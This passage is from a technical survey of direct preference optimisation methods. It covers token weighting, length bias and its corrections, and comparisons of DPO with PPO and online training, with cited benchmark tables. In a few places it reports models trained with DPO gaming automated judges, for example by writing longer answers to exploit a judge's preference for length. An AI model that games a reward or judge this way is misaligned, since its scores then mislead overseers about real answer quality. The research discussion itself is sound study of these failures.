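A token's position in the answer matters too. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained models on only the first part of each answer in a preference pair. They trained explicit reward models from Gemma 2B on four datasets and measured accuracy on RewardBench. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on one of the datasets, Skywork, and had GPT-4o judge its answers on AlpacaEval 2. All figures are percentages.

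| Training | Full answers | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, Skywork | 75.9 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 70.0 | 69.9 |
| Reward model, UltraFeedback | 73.9 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 70.2 | 63.6 |
| Reward model, RLHFlow | 66.0 | 72.2 | 69.7 | 62.4 | 55.6 |
| Reward model, SHP | 70.1 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 68.8 | 67.1 |
| DPO, Skywork (length-adjusted win rate) | 24.9 | 25.2 | 24.9 | 23.5 | 21.1 |

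Training on half of each answer worked about as well as training on the whole answer. People wrote the answers in SHP, so the pattern is not just a product of how language models write. The pattern also appears in explicit reward models, which suggests that much of it comes from the data rather than from DPO's score.

Some categories changed more than the totals did. With half of each Skywork answer, accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 80.7% to 73.2%, while accuracy on reasoning rose from 70.4% to 77.7%. The improvement on RLHFlow came almost entirely from reasoning. DPO training on full answers raised the win rate by only 3.5 points, from 21.5%. With so small a gain and no error bars, the 0.3-point difference between full and half answers means little. Training on the first quarter did not improve the win rate.

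A trained model also differs most from its reference model near the start of an answer. Qi and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of a DPO-trained Llama 3 8B with those of its reference model and found that the KL divergence was highest for the first tokens and fell as the answer went on. They then let the trained model write the first part of each answer and the reference model write the rest. For a given total divergence, a reward model scored these answers higher than answers from a blend of the two models.

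Judges may still care about the second half of an answer. The opening usually predicts the quality of the rest, and later tokens also follow from earlier ones. Once the trained model has begun a numbered list, the starting model would continue it in much the same way, so the two models assign similar probabilities to the later items even if those items matter to the judge. The first halves could not predict the preference between two proofs that are identical until one makes a mistake in its last line. Qi and colleagues warn that training on beginnings may raise benchmark scores while taking a model further from what people value. They add that DPO's own limitations might keep it from learning much from later tokens.

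*Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025), by Ruichen Shao and colleagues, builds the early-token pattern into DPO by giving later tokens in an answer less weight. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* that such weights depend on a token's position, not its meaning.

### Where token weights come from

Most token-weighting methods replace the margin with

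$$M_a = \beta \sum_t a_t^{\,w} \rho_t^{\,w} \;-\; \beta \sum_t a_t^{\,l} \rho_t^{\,l},$$

where $a_t$ is the weight of a token and $\rho_t$ is its log-ratio. DPO is the case in which every weight is 1.

Weighting tokens unequally removes part of DPO's justification, because the values of unfinished answers cancel out of the sum only if every log-ratio counts equally. In the earlier example about Australia's capital, when "berra" always follows "Can", the entire score of "Canberra" comes from "Can". A weight of zero on that token would cut the margin over "Sydney" from 1 to 0.62, although the reward of each answer would be the same. Huang, Li and colleagues prove a bound on how far the solution of a weighted loss can lie from the true optimum, but the bound grows with answer length and the largest weight. With their own weights, the heaviest token in an average answer counts about 33 times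 as much as it does in DPO, so the bound is too loose to be useful unless the log-ratios are close to zero.

The simplest weighting is based on token frequency. Saini and colleagues count how often each token type appears in the first 4,000 training pairs. They give a weight of 0 to every type that makes up more than 0.2% of the tokens, which removes about 50 types from the score, and a weight of 1 to the rest. The model still reads the masked tokens, and their probabilities can still change because all tokens share the model's parameters.

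The mask also changes how much weight each pair gets in training. Suppose the frequent tokens contribute 2 to the margin $M$ and the others contribute 1. DPO scales the pair's gradient by $\sigma(-M)$, which is $\sigma(-3)$, or about 0.05, without the mask and $\sigma(-1)$, or about 0.27, with it. The gradient on the remaining tokens therefore gets more than five times the weight. Part of any benefit from the mask could come from this extra weight rather than from ignoring the right tokens.

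Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*, start from nearly the opposite premise. They argue that whatever both answers have in common is likely to be what answers the question, so it should count for more. Their method, OTPO, takes the network's last-layer representation of each token and computes the distance $D_{ij}$ between token $i$ of the preferred answer and token $j$ of the rejected one. It then looks for the cheapest way to match the two answers:

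$$\min_\Gamma \; \sum_{i,j} \Gamma_{ij} D_{ij} + \epsilon_1 \sum_{i,j} \Gamma_{ij} \log \Gamma_{ij} + \epsilon_2 K(\Gamma).$$

Here $\Gamma_{ij}$ is the amount of weight that connects the two tokens. The middle term spreads the weight out, and $K$ is a penalty that keeps each token's total over all its connections close to 1, the weight it has in DPO. A token's final weight is this total, rescaled so that each answer's weights add up to the length of the shorter answer. Tokens with a close counterpart in the other answer therefore gain weight.

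In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the preferred answer begins "The capital of France is Paris," and the rejected answer also mentions Paris. "Paris" gets a weight of 1.24 in the preferred answer and 1.13 in the rejected one, where it is the heaviest token. But the heaviest tokens in the preferred answer are "The", at 1.48, and the first comma, at 1.28. The frequency mask removes this kind of token. If both answers contain the same correct statement, giving it extra weight also pushes the same words up more strongly in the preferred answer and down more strongly in the rejected one.

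Huang, Li and colleagues get their weights from the model's own judgement. They show the reference policy both answers, prompt it to name the better one with a single letter, and record how much attention each answer token receives as the model produces that letter. Attention determines how much each earlier token contributes to the computation at the current one. They average the result over both orders of the answers. The first token receives a disproportionate 8% to 13% of the total, apparently because of a quirk in how language models distribute attention, so they reset its share to the average. Words such as "Yes", "No" and "False" get some of the highest weights. Researchers still dispute whether attention reveals what a network relies on, and Huang, Li and colleagues do not assume that it does.

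*Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces TI-DPO, which uses gradients instead. It measures how sensitive the highest logit at the last position of an answer is to each earlier token's embedding. This identifies the tokens that affect the model's most confident prediction of the next token, which need not be the tokens that made the answer better. TI-DPO mixes these scores with a bell curve that favours the middle of the answer, because language models tend to make less use of the middle of a text. Favouring the middle is hard to reconcile with the evidence that preferences show up early. The method also adds a term to the loss that draws newly generated text towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one.

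A token-level reward can also come from DPO itself. *TGDPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the log-ratios of a model already trained with DPO as the reward, and multiplies β at each token by a positive function of it. The derivation splits the RLHF objective into a separate problem for each token. To make these problems solvable, it treats the text so far as coming from a fixed dataset, although it actually comes from the policy being trained. The method also depends on the quality of DPO's token scores, which Gao and colleagues found to be much worse at locating an error than at ranking whole solutions.

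In *TokenRatio*, Nguyen and colleagues propose TBPO, which changes the preference model instead of the weights. It applies Bradley-Terry at every step, correcting for any lead that one answer already has. One version estimates this correction with an extra network, and a second replaces that network with a difference between two KL divergences. In both versions, every step is given the label of the whole pair, so a false claim in a preferred answer still counts as the better choice. Nguyen and colleagues report better alignment, more stable training and more varied answers than with DPO.

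### Measured gains

The table compares length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 from two studies that each compared several methods. Both studies used Llama 3 8B Instruct, and Saini and colleagues also used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. TDPO is an earlier method that adds token-level KL terms to DPO. GPT-4-turbo judged the answers for Saini and colleagues, and GPT-4o-mini judged them for Huang, Li and colleagues.

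| Method | Saini and colleagues, Qwen | Saini and colleagues, Llama | Huang, Li and colleagues, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 33.9 ± 1.1 |
| DPO | 49.7 ± 0.7 | 50.4 ± 0.7 | 49.0 ± 0.0 |
| TDPO | 49.9 ± 0.7 | 50.0 ± 0.7 | 37.0 ± 1.0 |
| TGDPO | 51.4 ± 0.7 | 52.0 ± 0.6 | – |
| TI-DPO | – | – | 35.0 ± 0.5 |
| OTPO | – | – | 52.3 ± 1.1 |
| Attention weights | – | – | 60.2 ± 0.6 |
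| Frequency mask | 52.8 ± 0.5 | 53.1 ± 0.6 | – |

Huang, Li and colleagues' error bars are 95% confidence intervals from three evaluations of the same trained model, so they leave out the variation that would come from training again. Saini and colleagues call their error bars uncertainty estimates but don't define them.

The frequency mask's lead of about 3 points over DPO is larger than these error bars. Its lead was smaller on Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1-mini as judge. The mask scored 53.4 ± 0.6 against DPO's 52.1 ± 0.7 with Qwen, and 36.5 ± 0.5 against 34.9 ± 0.7 with Llama. The gain on AlpacaEval 2 also depends heavily on how many token types the mask removes. With Llama, masking about 50 types gave 53.1%, but masking about 25 gave 48.2% and about 100 gave 42.7%, both below DPO. If frequent tokens only diluted the preference, removing the 25 most frequent ones should have helped a little.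 The peak at 50 suggests that the benefit is fragile, or that choosing the best setting after seeing the results exaggerates it.

The control experiments are also inconclusive. Masks of 50 random, moderately frequent or rare types scored between 49.6% and 50.2%, about the same as DPO. But 50 such types cover far less text than the 50 most frequent ones, so these masks should hardly change the loss. A fair control would mask about 21,000 random types, enough to cover as much text as the 50 most frequent. Saini and colleagues used such sets to count shared tokens but report no training run with them.

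In Li and colleagues' own experiments with Llama 3 8B, OTPO raised the length-adjusted win rate from DPO's 48.1% to 53.4%. A control version that weighted all tokens within an answer equally, but still matched the total weight of the two answers, reached 52.6%. About 85% of the gain therefore came from balancing the totals, and only about 15% from weighting some tokens more than others. OTPO gained less over DPO in other tests, with 1.7 points for the same model on another dataset and between 0.5 and 1.0 points for Llama 3.2 3B.

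Experiments with attention weights provide the best evidence that the choice of tokens matters. Huang, Li and colleagues keep the total weight of each answer the same as in DPO, so the balance between the two answers cannot explain their result. Llama 3 8B Instruct had a win rate of 60.8% when trained with its own attention weights, but 48.5% when trained with those of a weaker model. The weaker model's weights thus eliminated the whole advantage over DPO. Attention weights from the stronger model raised the weaker one's win rate from 21.6% to 27.0%.

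The advantage does not extend to every benchmark. On Arena-Hard, attention weights scored 52.3 ± 0.7 with Llama 3 8B Instruct, below DPO's 55.3 ± 1.6. With the weaker model, attention weights scored 50.8 ± 1.9 on Arena-Hard, well above DPO's 38.3 ± 0.4, but the two were level on AlpacaEval 2. Huang, Li and colleagues also tried asking the model to rate the importance of each phrase from 1 to 5. These explicit ratings beat DPO on both benchmarks, with 61.4% on Arena-Hard and 58.0% on AlpacaEval 2, even though the researchers could use only about 10,000 of the training pairs.

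Results for the same method vary widely between studies. Zhu and colleagues report that TGDPO gains up to 6.2 points on AlpacaEval 2, but in Saini and colleagues' comparison it gained less than 2. TDPO was level with DPO in one study and 12 points behind it in the other. Yang, Lin and colleagues report average scores, without error bars, of 62.3 for TI-DPO and 57.7 for DPO over three models and six benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding, truthfulness and instruction-following. In their ablation on Llama 3.2 3B, TI-DPO scored 63.5 on instruction-following, compared with 58.0 with equal token weights and 55.0 with random ones, which suggests that its weights helped. Yet in Huang, Li and colleagues' comparison, TI-DPO barely improved on the untrained model, even after they tried several settings, and they did not find out why.

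Models also supplied the preferences in most of these experiments. Saini et al. and Li et al. used the reward model ArmoRM to choose the preferred and rejected answers, and Huang, Li et al. used pairs ranked by PairRM for Llama 3 8B Instruct. The gains therefore mainly show that token weights can bring a model's answers closer to what other models prefer.

Li and colleagues had two experts compare each trained model's answers with the untrained model's on 50 questions. The experts preferred OTPO's answers 62% and 64% of the time, and DPO's 46% and 50%. With 50 questions, each percentage has a standard error of about 7 points, and the experts' judgements correlated at only 0.37.

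## How does the length of an answer affect the score?

DPO adds up log-ratios, so the number of tokens in an answer can change its score as much as their content. Suppose β is 0.1 and every token has a log-ratio of +0.02, meaning that training has made it 2% more probable. A 500-token answer then has an implicit reward of 1.0 and a 50-token answer has 0.1. This margin of 0.9 corresponds to a predicted 71% of judges preferring the long answer. If every log-ratio is −0.02 instead, the rewards are −1.0 and −0.1, and the short answer scores higher by the same margin.

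Length therefore magnifies the average log-ratio, which favours long answers when the average is positive and short ones when it is negative. The sign depends partly on where the answer came from. The average log-ratio over answers sampled from the trained policy is KL(π‖π_ref), which is never negative, while the average over answers sampled from the reference policy is never positive. Scores should therefore tend to rise with length on the trained policy's own answers and fall with length on the reference policy's. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) estimated the average over the trained policy's own answers at 0.018 and 0.033 per token for two DPO-trained models, so the +0.02 in the example is realistic.

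*Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) describes the implicit reward as tending to increase with length, but this holds only where the average log-ratio per token is positive. DPO's theory does not require a length bias. At the optimum, two equally good answers to a prompt have the same total log-ratio, so the longer one has a smaller average per token. Length distorts the score when training shifts the log-ratios of all tokens by similar amounts, regardless of the answer's quality.

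Length also affects the gradient, because a 500-token answer contributes ten times as many terms as a 50-token one. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) argue in *SimPO* that long answers can therefore dominate training.

### Labellers and judges

Training on the choices of labellers who favour long answers would give a length bias even to a score that had none of its own. Ferrara and colleagues studied MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of answers. When one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, the longer one won about 73% of the time. Some of those longer answers were presumably better, but Ferrara and colleagues prove that votes alone cannot separate quality from labellers' bias towards length. If every labeller's bias towards long answers rises by some amount and the true reward of long answers falls by the same amount, the predicted votes do not change.

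Judges can have the same bias at evaluation. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, cite an earlier finding that models' win rates, with GPT-4 as the judge, had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of different tokens in their answers. If labellers and judges both favour length, a model that has only learned to write longer answers will appear to have improved.

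*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced the length-adjusted win rate to correct for this. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, the method fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length between the two answers. It then estimates how often the model would win if the lengths were equal. For example, if the model contributes 0.2 to the log-odds and its extra length contributes 0.8, the raw win rate is 73% and the adjusted one is 55%. The adjustment raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's user votes from 0.93 to 0.98. Length still has some effect, though. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's adjusted win rate varied between 23% and 29% depending on the answer length requested.

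### A penalty on length

Park and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on HH-RLHF and on summaries of Reddit posts. Preferred answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in HH-RLHF and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries. But the trained models' answers were about twice as long as those in the data, and longest when β was small.

To prevent this, Park and colleagues subtract $\alpha |y|$ from the reward in the RLHF objective, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. Repeating DPO's derivation gives the loss

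$$-\log \sigma\big(M + \alpha |y_w| - \alpha |y_l|\big).$$

The length term reduces how much the policy has to learn from long preferred answers, even though its plus sign looks like a bonus for them. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a preferred answer that is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one adds 1 inside the brackets. The policy then needs a margin of 2 to reach the loss that DPO reaches at 3. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens shorter, the policy needs a margin of 4.

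The length penalty shortened answers considerably. At a fixed β, it made no statistically significant difference to win rates against the dataset's preferred answers, with GPT-4 judging 256 answers per model. Park and colleagues did find a gain when they compared models whose answers were equally long. Penalised models with a small β matched the length of unpenalised ones with β = 0.5, and their win rates were nearly 20% higher on HH-RLHF and nearly 15% higher on the summaries. Part of this gain came from the smaller β, which let the penalised models move further from the reference policy, while the penalty kept their answers from getting longer as they did so.

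In one pair of HH-RLHF runs, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of a pass over the data, and its win rate peaked at that point. The length-penalised model's win rate kept rising for two passes and ended higher, with answers almost half as long. Park and colleagues suspect that ordinary DPO quickly learns to exploit the judge's preference for longer answers and then fails to learn subtler aspects of quality.

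Park and colleagues also looked for length bias in the implicit reward itself. The reward had little or no correlation with length on the dataset's answers, but on answers the trained models wrote, length explained 30–46% of its variance, even with the length penalty. They attribute this to the reward extrapolating badly beyond its training data. A simpler possible cause is that the per-token log-ratios of a policy's own answers are positive on average, so their sum should grow with length even if the labels contained no length bias.

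### Comparing equal numbers of tokens

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, attribute part of the length bias to summing log-ratios over tokens. Their method, SamPO, uses the same number of log-ratios from both answers. If the answers have 500 and 50 tokens, SamPO computes the margin from 50 randomly chosen tokens of the longer answer and all 50 of the shorter one. In the opening example, both rewards become 0.1 and the margin is zero.

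To show that length affects DPO, Lu and colleagues split UltraFeedback into two sets of 27,000 pairs, one where the preferred answer was longer and one where it was shorter. They trained Tulu 2 13B on each set with DPO and with SamPO, then averaged its scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge and instruction-following. The model scored 49.7 before training. With DPO, it scored 51.0 after training on the first set but only 40.6 after training on the second. With SamPO, it scored 50.8 and 49.7, so SamPO prevented the drop on the second set but didn't improve the average score.

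Lu and colleagues explain the collapse by saying that DPO underestimates the reward of short preferred answers. The opening example suggests a more specific cause. When the preferred answer is always shorter, making every token less probable widens the margin, so DPO can lower the loss by degrading the model's output in general. Lu and colleagues also attribute verbosity to overestimated rewards contributing more to the gradient, but a wider margin reduces the factor $\sigma(-M)$. Length instead increases the number of terms that this factor multiplies.

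The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent, and average answer lengths in tokens after training on all of UltraFeedback.

| Method | Tulu 2 13B, win rate | Tulu 2 13B, length | Llama 3 8B, win rate | Llama 3 8B, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.0 | 262 | 22.9 | 421 |
| DPO | 15.0 | 372 | 23.2 | 422 |
| Length penalty | 13.4 | 250 | 27.4 | 377 |
| SamPO | 17.6 | 339 | 32.0 | 375 |

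The penalty produced the shortest answers from Tulu but a lower win rate than DPO, so shortening alone did not help. SamPO improved both models, but this may not be only because it removes length from the score. Lu and colleagues also tried averaging each answer's log-ratios and multiplying by the mean length of the two answers. This removes length from the comparison just as thoroughly, but it scored 14.5% with Tulu, slightly below DPO. The two methods differ in the scale of the margin and in SamPO's randomness. The randomness does not seem essential, since Li and colleagues' control with equal token weights has the same average margin as SamPO and also beat DPO.

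Lu and colleagues also had 30 annotators mark answers from a 72-billion-parameter model as acceptable or incorrect. The share of acceptable answers was 70.0% before preference training, 72.0% after DPO and 78.2% after SamPO. The largest gain over DPO was in logical reasoning, from 73.3% to 83.6%. Each of the three test areas had at least 500 cases, so sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap that large. These human ratings are the study's best evidence that SamPO improves answers, since they do not depend on an automatic judge.

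### Averages without a reference policy

SimPO, the method of Meng and colleagues, averages over tokens and drops the reference policy. An answer's score is

$$\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

which is β times the average log-probability of its tokens. An answer of 200 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each gets the same score as one of 20 such tokens. The loss is $-\log\sigma$ of the difference between the two scores minus a constant $\gamma$, a fixed version of Amini and colleagues' offset.

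Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with DPO in four set-ups based on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. SimPO's length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 3.8 to 6.4 points higher. When the researchers replaced SimPO's average log-probability with a sum, the two Mistral models' win rates fell from 21.5% to 11.9% and from 32.1% to 19.1%, and the models wrote long, repetitive text. Averaging therefore matters when there is no reference policy, but this result is weaker evidence about DPO, whose ratio already offsets some of the effect of length. The rank correlation between an answer's length and its average log-probability was 0.82 with the sum, 0.59 with DPO and 0.34 with SimPO.

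A weaker correlation did not mean shorter answers. *AlphaPO* (2025) credits SimPO with better results "without increasing response length", yet SimPO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were 13–26% longer than DPO's in three of the four set-ups. Lu and colleagues saw the opposite with Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF, where SimPO's answers averaged 15 tokens. One reply was just "Sure!" where the preferred answer offered to send links. GPT-4 still favoured SimPO's answers over the starting model's 79% of the time. On Reddit summaries, where SimPO's answers were also very short, its win rate was only 33%.

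SimPO drops the reference policy, which cut training time by about 20% and memory use by about 10% but removed the explicit tie to the starting model. Meng and colleagues rely on a low learning rate and varied data to keep the policy close to that model, and acknowledge that training could in principle reach a low loss while the model degenerates. With the Llama 3 base model, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 46.3% to 31.5% with SimPO and to 38.7% with DPO. With the instruction-tuned Llama, both methods lowered accuracy from 68.7% to about 50%, so keeping the reference policy did not reliably protect mathematical ability. SimPO also loses DPO's correction for how common a wording is, so "U.S. of A." starts with a much lower score than "United States".

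Models generate answers according to the product of their token probabilities, but SimPO scores an answer by its average log-probability per token. Ten tokens at 0.5 each have a product of about 0.001, while 100 tokens at 0.6 each have a product of about $7 \times 10^{-23}$. SimPO scores the longer answer higher, although the model is about $10^{19}$ times as likely to write the shorter one. This undermines the main argument for SimPO's score, which is that it makes the reward ranking agree with the likelihood ranking at generation. Meng and colleagues supported that argument by finding that average log-probability misordered nearly half of the training pairs that DPO's score ranked correctly, and *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) repeats the argument. Chen and colleagues object that nobody knows how to sample from length-normalised likelihoods. These objections do not undermine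 the measured win rates.

### Averaging with a reference policy

A less drastic change keeps the reference policy and divides DPO's score by the answer's length. Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of such losses. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on another released model, uses the mean log-ratio with β = 5, because a reward gap computed from the sum can partly reflect length.

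Dividing by length amounts to giving each answer its own β. In the Limite set-up, a 50-token answer has an effective β of 0.1 and a 500-token answer has 0.01. This weakens the theoretical link to RLHF, because the term $\beta \log Z(x)$ no longer cancels when the two answers differ in length.

When Huang, Li and colleagues added length normalisation to their attention-weighted version of DPO, its scores on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard fell significantly. They suggest that the normalised loss favours a high average reward per token over a high total reward for the answer. Normalising also lowers the effective β, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of length.

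### Better answers or only shorter ones?

Several methods shorten answers without an obvious loss of quality. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports better performance with answers 10–40% shorter. Some earlier methods do less well in newer comparisons. In Saini and colleagues' 2026 tests with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, SimPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 47.8%, compared with 49.7% for DPO. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) found that length penalties shortened answers only a little when applied to repeated rounds of DPO.

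Ferrara and colleagues ran a more informative test on MultiPref, with three training runs per method. Their method, BA-DPO, adds a term to the margin in the same place as Park and colleagues' penalty. The term depends on whether one answer is at least 1.5 times as long as the other, and its size is learned from the votes during training rather than chosen by engineers. The table gives the average answer length in tokens, the length gap and the score from an explicit reward model. The length gap is the implicit reward's accuracy on pairs that meet the 1.5-times threshold minus its accuracy on other pairs. A positive gap suggests that the implicit reward still uses length to predict the label.

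| Method | Qwen 0.5B: tokens | Gap | Judge | Llama 8B: tokens | Gap | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 289 | – | −1.34 | 310 | – | 4.85 |
| DPO | 385 | 0.13 | −0.66 | 378 | 0.10 | 6.52 |
| Length penalty | 311 | −0.04 | −0.74 | 317 | −0.04 | 5.73 |
| SamPO | 421 | 0.09 | −0.76 | 383 | 0.06 | 6.70 |
| BA-DPO, one shared bias | 341 | 0.02 | −0.66 | 344 | 0.03 | 6.10 |

With the small Qwen model, the length penalty removed most of DPO's added length and BA-DPO removed about half. Neither changed the judge's score by more than the uncertainty between runs, so much of the added length was unnecessary for this judge's score. With Llama, shorter answers scored lower, but the judge ranked the methods almost exactly by length, so the scores cannot show whether quality fell too. None of these methods clearly beat DPO on judged quality.

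The negative gaps suggest that the penalty overcorrected and made the score favour short answers more than the labellers did. SamPO's answers were longer than DPO's with Qwen and about as long with Llama. Equalising the number of tokens removes length from the sum, but the data still reflect the labellers' preference for long answers.

The published length penalty, $\alpha = 0.02$, cut the Qwen model's answers to 138 tokens, so Ferrara and colleagues had to use a weaker one. At the published setting, 70% of answers used Markdown formatting, compared with 62% under DPO and 58% for the reference policy. The labellers favoured formatting about as strongly as length, so heavily penalising length led the model to use more formatting instead.

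## Do models trained with DPO write worse answers than models trained against an explicit reward model?

Models trained with DPO write worse answers in most controlled comparisons. The smallest difference is less than one point on an average of benchmarks, and the largest is on competitive programming, where DPO fails completely. Much of the difference seems to come from the answers DPO trains on, since the same loss gives better results when the model writes new answers during training and an explicit reward model labels them.

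Ranking accuracy and win rate diverged in Chen and colleagues' Pythia run, which suggests that a model can rank given answers well and still write poor ones. The experiments below therefore measure the quality of the answers that trained models write.

### The original experiments

The first results, from 2023, favoured DPO. Rafailov and colleagues started with a task where they knew the true reward. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on film reviews, then used a sentiment classifier both to label pairs of continuations and to grade the trained models. Over 22 runs of DPO, PPO (the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF) and simpler methods, DPO got the highest reward at every KL divergence from the reference policy. It beat PPO even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores instead of a learned reward model. DPO and PPO have the same optimum in theory, so PPO did worse here because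 it failed to reach that optimum.

GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, was trained with each method to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared the results with human-written summaries. DPO won 61% of comparisons and PPO 57%, both at temperature 0, where the model always writes its most probable next token. At higher temperatures, which make sampling more random, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the base GPT-J, while DPO's held up better. On news articles, which neither method had trained on, DPO won 36% and PPO 26%.

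Human raters who compared the two methods' summaries of Reddit posts chose DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose DPO's 54% of the time when its prompt mentioned conciseness and 47% when it did not, so changing the prompt reversed which method it preferred.

The dialogue experiment had no working PPO baseline, because the public PPO-trained model that Rafailov and colleagues tried did no better than the base Pythia 2.8B. As a rough substitute, they sampled 128 answers from a fine-tuned model and used an explicit reward model to pick the best. DPO matched or beat this method, which takes far too much computation for everyday use.

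### Better-tuned reinforcement learning

A win over an untuned PPO is weak evidence for DPO, because PPO has many settings and bad ones can leave a model worse than it was before reinforcement learning. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, trained Code Llama 34B on APPS, a collection of programming problems. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems within five attempts. A baseline PPO lowered this to 18.0%. Rescaling the advantages, using much larger batches, and letting the reference policy slowly follow the trained one raised it to 44.4%.

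Xu and colleagues compared the improved PPO with DPO on ordinary conversations from the HH-RLHF dataset, using Llama 2 7B, and found that PPO had a modest advantage. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%, with 28% ties. Against the dataset's preferred answers, PPO won 57% of comparisons and DPO won 55%.

The programming results were much more lopsided. In the table, iterative DPO means that the model wrote programs and was then trained with DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect ones, identified by running test cases. The APPS columns give the percentage of problems solved within five attempts. For CodeContest, a harder set of problems, the model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten that passed the public tests.

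| Code Llama 34B | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 38.6 | 3.9 | 15.2 |
| DPO on the dataset's programs | – | – | 0.0 |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| PPO | 44.4 | 9.1 | 22.4 |

The DPO model scored zero because it wrote meaningless fragments of code. Correct and incorrect programs often share many lines, so entangled gradients may have contributed, though Xu and colleagues did not test this. PPO's reward came from running the programs on test cases, not from a learned reward model, so the table supports reinforcement learning when a program can check the answer but provides little evidence about learned rewards. PPO's advantage also depended on model size. With the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, PPO solved 29.4% of the introductory problems, slightly fewer than the fine-tuned model's 30.0%.

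Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, made the broadest comparison of DPO with learned rewards. They started every run from Tulu 2 13B, trained the reward model on the same pairs as DPO, and took PPO's prompts from the same dataset. The table gives average scores over 11 benchmarks, grouped into six categories. Tulu 2 scored 56.8 before preference training.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
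|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO outscored DPO on all five datasets, but by only 0.7 points on average. It scored 2.9 points higher in coding and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. Its average lead of 2.3 points in safety came almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

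Ivison and colleagues also found that a better reward model did not always lead to better answers. Training the 13-billion-parameter reward model on a wider mixture of data raised its RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8, but the average score of the policy trained against it fell from 62.2 to 61.6. A 70-billion-parameter reward model, trained on UltraFeedback alone, raised the policy's accuracy on school mathematics from 53% to 58% but its overall average by only 0.6 points. For explicit reward models too, skill at ranking given answers is an unreliable guide to the quality of the trained model's writing.

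### The same loss with newly written answers

DPO and PPO differ in their algorithm, their reward and the source of their training answers, so comparing them directly cannot show which of these causes a difference in answer quality. Two studies kept the loss fixed and varied the source of the answers. Offline training uses answers from a fixed dataset, while in online training the current policy writes pairs of answers and an explicit reward model labels them. The reward model was trained on the same fixed dataset, so online training uses no extra human judgements.

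Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used the IPO loss with models of 770 million parameters. A much larger preference model labelled the original data and judged the results in place of people. On all four datasets, online training reached a higher peak win rate, and it usually did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model. Tuning cannot explain the gap, because they tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training.

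They then tested several possible causes, including whether online training benefits only from seeing more varied answers. If so, its data should work just as well offline, so they saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained a new model on them. This hardly helped on most datasets, although Chatbot Arena was a possible exception. Shuffling did harm only when there was a lot of it. It seems to matter that the model trains on each pair while it is still likely to write answers like those in the pair.

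Training on better answers did not close the gap between offline and online methods either. When Tang and colleagues trained a model offline on pairs of answers from the finished online policy, which had a very high win rate, the model improved only slightly on its starting point. Using larger policies, up to 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap slowly. The offline models ranked 60–70% of the dataset's pairs correctly, compared with just under 50% for the online models, but the online models wrote better answers.

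Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ran a similar test with DPO itself, comparing offline and online versions on Pythia models trained to summarise Reddit posts. The online version sampled 25 summaries per post and applied DPO to the two that an explicit reward model ranked highest and lowest. Both versions used the same starting model, settings and number of training steps. As judged by GPT-4o, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same with less preference data. A round of online DPO also improved a model that had already finished offline DPO, without any new human labels.

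This is the best evidence that an explicit reward model can get more out of a preference dataset than DPO alone. It comes from small models and one task, but it is the task on which DPO had beaten PPO in 2023. That earlier result was probably due more to a weak PPO baseline than to an advantage of the implicit reward.

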